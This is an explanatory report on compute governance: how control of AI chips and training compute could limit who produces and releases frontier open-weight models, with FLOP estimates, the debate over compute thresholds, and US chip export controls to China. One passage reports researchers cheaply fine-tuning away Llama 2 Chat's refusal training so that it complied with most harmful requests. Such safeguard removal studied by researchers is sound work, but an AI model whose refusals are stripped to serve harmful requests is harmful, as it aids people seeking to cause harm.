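# Training compute and chip access as a limit on who can produce frontier AI models

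## Why training compute limits who can produce model weights

Compute governance means using control over computing power ("compute") to influence who develops artificial intelligence and on what terms. Training a leading AI model occupies thousands of specialised chips for months, so a government that decides who may buy or rent those chips has some influence over who can produce such a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this approach, with purposes ranging from widening access for university researchers to enforcing safety rules. A narrower purpose is to keep dangerous models from becoming files that anyone can download.

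### Weights and irreversible release

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They hold most of what makes the model useful, and they fit in files that can be copied like any others. Anyone with a copy can run the model and change its behaviour with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download but usually withholds the training data and code. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-weight" rather than the looser "open source".

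Nobody can recall model weights once others have downloaded them. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, describe release as irreversible, whereas a developer can open a closed model at any time. After release, the developer can no longer see who uses the model or cut off people who misuse it, and its fixes reach only users who choose to install them.

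The safeguards are also easy to remove. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment on Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. With $200 and a single chip, researchers undid the training that made the model refuse harmful requests, and it then complied with the vast majority of them. One person can then share the altered copy with everyone else. But running and fine-tuning the largest models still takes a good deal of hardware and skill, and Tse and colleagues think the added risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

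Open weights also do a lot of good. Outsiders can audit a model instead of trusting its developer's account, some safety research requires direct access to the weights, and an organisation with sensitive data can run the model on its own premises. For most models, these benefits may well outweigh the harm. The worry is about the few models whose release would give people dangerous abilities they could not get elsewhere.

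### Why one developer's restraint achieves little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "marginal risk" as how far a release raises the danger to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a sensible test of a single release, and it also explains why a cautious developer can achieve so little alone, since withholding one model does not remove the danger that others already pose.

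In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of the practical know-how that biological work requires. Open-weight models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well. If OpenAI had kept its weights private, anyone wanting that level of help could have downloaded a rival's model. This is only one test, and doing well on it is some distance from producing a working weapon, but the same problem would arise with a more dangerous model if rivals released comparable weights.

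Economists call this a collective-action problem. Only the developer that withholds its weights loses users and influence by doing so, but the benefit comes only if every capable rival withholds too. The least cautious developer therefore decides the outcome for everyone. After the first release, later developers can truthfully say that their own releases add little. A developer about to be first can tell itself that a competitor is only weeks behind.

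The number of developers capable of producing a dangerous model affects how likely it is to be released. Suppose each developer would independently withhold the model with a probability of 90 per cent. With ten developers, the chance that all of them withhold it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With three, it is about 73 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is only illustrative, and real developers do not decide independently because they watch one another. Still, a policy that reduces the number of capable developers could lower the risk more than one that makes each developer slightly more careful, provided that the reckless ones are not among those that remain.

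### Producing, publishing and using weights

Governments can apply restraint when someone uses the weights, when a developer publishes them, or when a developer sets out to produce them.

Most product regulation targets use, punishing the person who causes harm or the firm that sold the product. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules for AI too, but doubt they will be enough for the worst risks. Regulators have little hope of finding every copy of a model, because a copy may run on a few dozen chips. Thieves can also steal and run weights that the developer never published. A single use can also do damage far from where it happens. If a model helps someone design a pathogen, the design can spread without the model.

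A developer that chooses not to publish a model still has it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a graded approach, in which developers tie each release to concrete safety tests and withhold any model they cannot release safely. This restricts only developers who accept the tests or whose governments impose them.

Governments can limit who produces model weights by controlling access to chips, and this works even on developers who would never agree to a release policy. But governments have to decide before training, when nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do, and the chips that would train a dangerous model would also train harmless ones. Sastry and colleagues therefore call compute controls a blunt tool, and would keep them for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. These controls also can't affect weights that are already online.

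### Why governments reach for compute

Skilled people make a model by combining data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues compare these inputs, and the finished model, on four properties that make something easier to govern.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
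| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, and the "medium" rating for excluding people from a trained model can apply only while the model's weights are private. But the contrast between compute and everything else is hard to dispute.

Large collections of chips are easy to notice. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The building needs permits and a large grid connection, and satellites can photograph it. Detection still has limits, because an owner could build underground, most large data centres do ordinary computing, and a photograph of the roof does not show which model is training inside.

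Chips are also excludable, meaning that their holder can keep other people from using them. A developer must own chips or rent them from a company that can cut off its access. A chip running one job is also unavailable for another. A dataset or a published algorithm has neither property, since any number of people can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

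Training compute is easier to check than a research team's talent because it can be calculated. It is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time, and it is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, 20,000 H100s running for 90 days at 30 per cent of their rated speed would perform about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Compute matters because a model's error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably as developers train with more of it, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. These laws are much less reliable for predicting when a particular ability will appear. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by spending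 more on larger clusters, which few organisations can afford.

### Who makes the chips

The fourth property, concentration, comes from how companies produce AI chips. One firm designs the chip, another fabricates it with machines from a third, memory makers supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and a packaging plant joins the parts.

Nvidia leads in chip design. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, above 90 per cent in early 2024. The lead has probably narrowed as cloud companies design their own chips. An analyst at KB Securities forecasts in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* that Nvidia will account for 38 per cent of demand for high-bandwidth memory in 2027, Google for 37 per cent and AMD for 13 per cent. Demand for memory is only a rough guide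 to chip output. All three companies are American, however, so a shift in market share among them does little to reduce the reach of US law.

The main chip fabricator is TSMC of Taiwan, which has about 90 per cent of the world's advanced capacity, according to the research group Epoch AI. TSMC and its competitors print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Canon and Nikon both tried to build their own EUV machines and gave up, according to Xataka's *ASML advierte*.

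High-bandwidth memory comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. According to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, SK hynix had 50 per cent of the market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung had 33 per cent. The article also reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against SK hynix's $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred this from regional export statistics.

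Memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor wafers. Phones and personal computers use the rest of those wafers. A control on memory or packaging would therefore affect little besides AI. Epoch AI also describes all three makers of high-bandwidth memory as effectively sold out, so a buyer barred by law has few other sources.

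Some steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59. This comparison comes from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with authors on the 2024 paper.

### The argument in five premises

These facts support an argument that governments can make the release of dangerous weights rarer by controlling access to chips. The argument needs all five premises below, and each is open to dispute. Sastry, Heim and their co-authors supplied most of the groundwork and many of the objections, although they were writing about AI governance in general and disagree among themselves about which measures are desirable.

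1. A model whose release would matter takes more compute than most actors can assemble. This is most plausible for general-purpose models at frontier scale, meaning those with training compute close to the largest known runs. It is weaker for specialised ones. AlphaFold 2, which outperforms people at predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A narrow model with dangerous biological skills might be just as cheap.

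2. Law can decide who gets the chips. The main suppliers sit in the United States or in places that work closely with it, and in 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Governments also have to want to use the power. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) notes that Washington has let Nvidia go on selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

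3. What leaks past the law is too little for such a model. Smugglers move chips across borders, and developers can rent them in someone else's data centre without ever possessing them. The premise allows for some of both. It fails only if one developer can gather enough for a frontier training run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume an ability to detect diversion and remote use which the controls themselves do not provide, so the size of the leak is hard to establish.

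4. Neither cheaper training nor substitute chips remove the need soon. Better algorithms reduce the compute that any given ability requires, year after year. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, reply that the most capable models will still come from a few large developers for as long as scaling pays. That answer is less comforting about published weights than about competition between states, since a model able to help with a weapon stays dangerous after better models have overtaken it. Substitutes are coming too. Huawei's AI chips already come from older lithography machines, and The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports, on the word of one source, that China now mass-produces machines of that older type itself. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet,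 has warned that squeezing China too hard may create a competitor.

5. Those who keep access will withhold dangerous weights or can be made to. Nothing about owning chips makes a developer cautious. Meta published Llama 2 and OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, and neither company was short of compute. Tse and colleagues count the spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories among the benefits of open weights, a reason to publish that some developers will hold sincerely. If the developers who keep their chips go on releasing at the frontier, chip controls will have changed whose weights the public downloads and left the danger roughly where it was.

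## How much training compute counts as frontier scale

The first premise holds only if training a model worth withholding takes more compute than most actors can assemble. Testing this requires a way to measure compute and an estimate of how much the leading developers use.

Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, one A100 completes 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

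### Two ways to count the operations

One estimate needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations.

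Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention. A mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token therefore takes about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 40 billion.

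The number of parameters is a poor guide to training compute because the amount of data matters just as much. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts its training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took more than five times as much compute.

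The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved in practice, falls when chips wait for data from memory or from one another. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers. Using the 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run would double the estimate of training compute.

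Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the total that Meta reports. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, which sustained about 400 trillion FLOP per second each, a utilisation of 41 per cent. At that rate, training would take the whole cluster about 67 days, or 26 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The calendar time must have been longer, because Meta did part of the training on 8,192 chips and logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory.

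*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that similar chips rent for $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. At those prices, 26 million GPU-hours would cost roughly $40 million to $80 million.

### The largest known runs

Few developers disclose as much as Meta did, so Epoch AI estimates the compute for the other runs from whatever is public, such as the number of chips, the training time or the cost. The last column below shows how many H100s it would take to do that much computation in 90 days at the speed Meta achieved.

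| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence label | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | 6,800 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision | 12,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | 21,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 48,000 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision | 150,000 |
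| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | None given | 160,000 |

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴.

The public estimates stop in 2025. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although several developers had released newer closed models. Epoch also found that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 by one year gives a projection of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

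The leading developers have the hardware for a larger training run than Grok 4's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.74 million H100s. A tenth of that could match Grok 4's training compute in under three months. A reasonable working figure for frontier scale in late 2026 is therefore at least 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and possibly several times more.

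A developer with fewer chips can train for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A developer that spreads a 90-day run over a year needs only a quarter of the chips, but if the growth trend holds, the largest runs will use five times as much compute by the time it finishes.

### What the final run leaves out

The table covers only final training runs. Before the final run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent over slightly later periods. These are shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments, so the final run's share of operations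 is probably higher.

If a newcomer needs five or ten times the compute of its final run, chip controls restrict it more than the table suggests. But a follower can skip many experiments because the leaders have already shown what works. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in their figures. The final run's higher share at MiniMax is consistent with it, but its share at Z.ai is not, and they consider three companies too few to settle the question.

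The final run has also changed. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text and then use post-training to shape its behaviour. Since late 2024 they have used much more reinforcement learning in post-training. The model attempts problems, often in mathematics or coding, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Most language models previously used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The new methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

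OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 was still better at coding and search. Epoch AI expected the reduction to be temporary, because once post-training takes up a large share of the compute budget, expanding it takes as much compute as expanding pretraining did. Reinforcement learning also makes the 6ND estimate less reliable, because the model generates many attempts and the formula counts only the tokens the model learns from.

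Inference compute is the compute used to run a finished model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research. Inference does not change a model's weights, but a model that works on a problem for longer can often solve harder ones. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference compute could make a model trained below a regulatory compute threshold as capable as models trained above it. However, a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. The user also has to pay for the extra compute on every task, so people who download weights still need chips to get the most from them.

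### Which weights are worth withholding

Frontier scale depends on how much compute rivals are using. GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020, and Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute five years later. A dangerous ability remains dangerous even after larger models are built. A model is worth withholding if it has a dangerous ability that no published model already has.

New abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, so only a few developers could publish a dangerous model at first, but that number then grows quickly. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 by the end of 2028.

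Suppose a dangerous ability requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. To keep it scarce, governments would have to continue denying people the equivalent of 32,000 H100s running for 90 days, even as that became a small fraction of a leading developer's cluster. Controls that only keep rivals some distance behind the frontier would delay the ability's spread without preventing it. Better algorithms would also lower the 10²⁶ figure over time.

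### Small biological models and fine-tuned copies

Training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a small model trained on biological data could be. AlphaFold 2 took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, which about 32 H100s, or four servers of the kind Meta used, could supply in 90 days. Chip controls seem unlikely to keep four servers away from someone building a more dangerous model of AlphaFold 2's size. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose serious risks, and would leave them partly to other regulation.

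Building on an older open-weight model takes much less compute, because its developer has already done the pretraining. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining, according to Ansari. Heim and Koessler put it at around 1 per cent, and at up to 14 per cent in the largest case they know of, apart from one small robotics model. For Llama 3.1 405B, 1 per cent is about 260,000 GPU-hours, or 1,000 H100s running for 11 days. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that fine-tuning and other techniques applied after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

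Under one proposal, only pretraining compute would count towards a threshold. Fine-tuning adds little to the total, and many companies may fine-tune the same model, so recounting each time would be a burden. That makes sense for a regulator handling reports. But because fine-tuning takes so little compute, the need for thousands of chips restrains whoever trains the original model but hardly affects anyone who starts from published weights.

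### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler argue that more compute lowers a model's prediction error, that lower error tends to bring more capability, and that more capability tends to bring more risk. Because each step is only a correlation, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Some supporters of training compute thresholds argue that better measures come too late because they require testing a model that already exists. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and a cloud company can verify it without seeing the data or the code. These supporters therefore want thresholds to act as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer testing. The safeguards a developer needs would then depend on the test results.

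Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that a compute threshold will select the right models, because better data and training methods keep improving what a given amount of compute can achieve, and because training compute leaves out gains from inference. As evidence, Hooker cites small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B. On one public leaderboard, a growing number of large models scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Hooker also objects that no government has explained why it chose its threshold.

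These comparisons are weaker than they look because they count parameters rather than compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3. The comparisons still show that a model's size is a poor guide to its abilities, and that developers are getting better performance from small models.

Hooker's other main claim is that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. Meta had some success forecasting how its 405B model would score on a set of science questions, using results from its older Llama 2 models and from small models trained with no more than 10²² FLOP each. The forecast was only slightly too low, but it covered one benchmark and one developer's training method, and predicting a test score is very different from predicting when a model could help someone build a weapon.

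Training compute seems to be a good guide to which of two models is more capable only when they differ by orders of magnitude. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A compute threshold can therefore distinguish a frontier model from a student project, but it can't rank the leading developers by how dangerous their models are.

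Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that adjusts to the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. This would keep the number of models under scrutiny manageable. But if the threshold rose with the frontier, a model could drop below it within a year or two while remaining just as dangerous, unless the other measures caught it. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower thresholds as algorithms improve, and to raise them if the models above them prove harmless or if they cover too many small developers.

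Both papers are about when a regulator should examine a model more closely, and an unnecessary examination only means some extra testing for the developer. Denying a developer chips does it far more harm, and no later test can show that the model would have been safe. Heim and Koessler hold that cruder measures should have lighter consequences, which is a reason not to deny chips based on compute alone. A filter can also flag many harmless models and still work, as long as it flags the dangerous ones. A limit on chips fails whenever someone can build a dangerous model with less compute than the limit allows, and the small models Hooker cites suggest that the compute needed keeps falling.

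## Export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022. These export controls probably do more than any other law to determine who can assemble a frontier-scale cluster, although the officials who wrote them were concerned with military rivalry, not the publication of model weights. The controls apply to chips and their buyers, and a developer's plans for releasing its models have little effect on how they apply.

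### How a chip comes to need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same, since 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the score by quoting the chip's speed in a different format.

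Under limits that BIS set in October 2023, a data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, giving a density of about 19. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. Without this test, a company could sell many small chips that each stayed below 4,800 and together did the work of H100s.

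TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and they don't have to enter the United States before being sold elsewhere. The US controls their export through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC uses American machines and chip designers use American software, so in practice the rule applies to nearly every advanced AI chip made outside China. A Taiwanese factory that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence breaks US law.

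BIS considers who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, are in group D:5 of the export rules. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in one of these countries or whose ultimate parent is. This applies even if the chips are going to a subsidiary in Singapore.

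Accounts differ on how consistently BIS applied the headquarters test. BIS confirmed the test in guidance on 31 May 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month enforcement gap before then, when Chinese firms may have bought chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's Hopper generation, without licences. Trump administration officials deny there was a gap. According to Legis1, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga objected at a July hearing that the guidance appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had already obtained. The test also did not cover Chinese companies that rent chips from a foreign owner, which BIS addressed in a separate rule in November 2026.

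A chip that needs a licence can still be exported if BIS approves the application. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its merits. BIS can therefore change who gets a chip without changing which chips need a licence, as it did for the H200 in January 2026.

### What each rule denied

The table gives the manufacturers' specifications for the main chips affected. TPP is rounded, except for the H20.

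| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China first restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 | 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | From launch |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 900 | 6,000 | From launch |
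| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | From launch |

In 2022, BIS restricted exports of the A100 and the H100, first through letters to the manufacturers and then through a general rule in October. Nvidia told investors that the government wanted to keep the chips away from military users in China, according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*. The October rule covered only chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second.

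Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with its links to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It calculated as fast as the H100, and Chinese developers could legally buy it for roughly seven months in 2023. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so slower links waste some time. Engineers can recover part of that time by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less.

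In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed limit and restricted the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just below the new limits. A lower tier of the rule covered certain chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 2,400, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of 2.9.

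This was a much deeper cut than the H800's. Matching the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 would take about 110,000 H20s at the same utilisation. However, the limits did not cover memory speed, which largely determines how fast a chip generates text, and the H20 can read its memory faster than an H100. Reinforcement learning involves generating many attempts, so the H20 suited a part of training that was about to grow.

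John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, suspected that the Chinese internet company Tencent was already using H20s in violation of a separate US restriction on chips destined for Chinese supercomputers. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he pointed to reports that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, probably in a cluster large enough to count as a supercomputer.

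In the last week of its term, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, with exemptions for about 18 close allies. Most other countries could have imported chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 790 million through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, although specially approved companies could have exceeded that limit. The rule would also have restricted exports of some unpublished model weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

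The new administration then changed course several times on sales to China. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, which halted sales, and in July it signalled that sales could resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials argued that Chinese companies could already get chips as good as the H20, according to Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*, though some colleagues privately disagreed. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs US lawmakers, reports that former officials were concerned that Washington was trading national security decisions for revenue or concessions.

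In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, which his administration had blocked in April.

### The conditions on the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the legal terms in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS now reviews export license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just under both limits, while Nvidia's B200 is far above them. To qualify, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

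To qualify for this review, the exporter has to certify that:

- sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need;
- the aggregate TPP of the product exported to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States;
- the chips are not for military users or weapons work, and the buyer will screen its own customers to keep such users from reaching the chips remotely;
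- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

The exporter must also name any of the buyer's customers in China, Russia and six other places who will rent the chips. BIS applies the case-by-case policy only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, the licence application still faces a presumption of denial.

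The 50 per cent cap preserves an American lead in the number of chips, but it does little to limit any one training run. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to American customers, it could export a million to China. Developing a model on the scale of Grok 4 takes about 160,000 chips of that speed for 90 days. The laboratory tests do not limit training either, because they only confirm a chip's capabilities.

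### Approvals and deliveries

The fullest account of the licences is the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, released on 19 November 2026. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved about a quarter of them. Mathur reports the exact number as 879,868, for the period from December 2025 to May 2026, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

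The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the former US official Chris McGuire calls it "astonishing" that such companies received more than 30 per cent of the total. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law.

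These quantities are large enough for frontier training. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models as open weights, received approval for 75,000 H200s. If each chip ran at the speed Meta achieved with H100s, they could match Grok 3's training compute in about six months. Together, all 879,868 chips could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, roughly five times Grok 4's total, but no single developer would have had them all.

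However, few of the approved chips are reported to have shipped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by 11 May 2026, the last date covered by the licensing records. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that only a very small quantity had shipped, against roughly $10 billion of approved licences. Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China. A Reuters report carried by The Standard adds that Nvidia described its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres as near zero in August.

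The approvals are therefore better evidence of what the US government would allow to be sold than of what Chinese developers have. Chinese policy may partly explain the difference, since the Congressional Research Service says that China restricts foreign firms' market access as domestic firms catch up. Nvidia's revenue figure also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or buy from smugglers.

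### The arguments for and against the controls

Supporters of the controls argue first that the chips could strengthen China's military. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 commits the United States to restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. The Democrats Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren cited this commitment in December 2025 when they objected to the H200 sales, and noted that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications". The January rule excludes military users, but the exclusion depends on Chinese buyers screening their own customers honestly, which American officials have few ways to check.

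Another argument is that China cannot yet make enough chips of its own. In July 2025, Moolenaar expected Huawei's manufacturing partner to produce about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. The Huawei figure is based on output staying at its 2024 level, so it may well be too low. Even so, BIS approved more than four times that number of H200-class chips in about six months.

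The administration replies that it is selling chips generations behind the latest ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Moolenaar (2025) describes the same H200s as generations beyond anything China can make. Both descriptions can be true, because the administration is comparing the H200 with Blackwell and Moolenaar with Huawei's chips. Moolenaar's comparison is more relevant to who can train a frontier model, because the H200's value to a Chinese developer depends on how much better it is than the developer's alternatives. He wants BIS to replace fixed limits with one that stays just ahead of the best chip China can produce in quantity.

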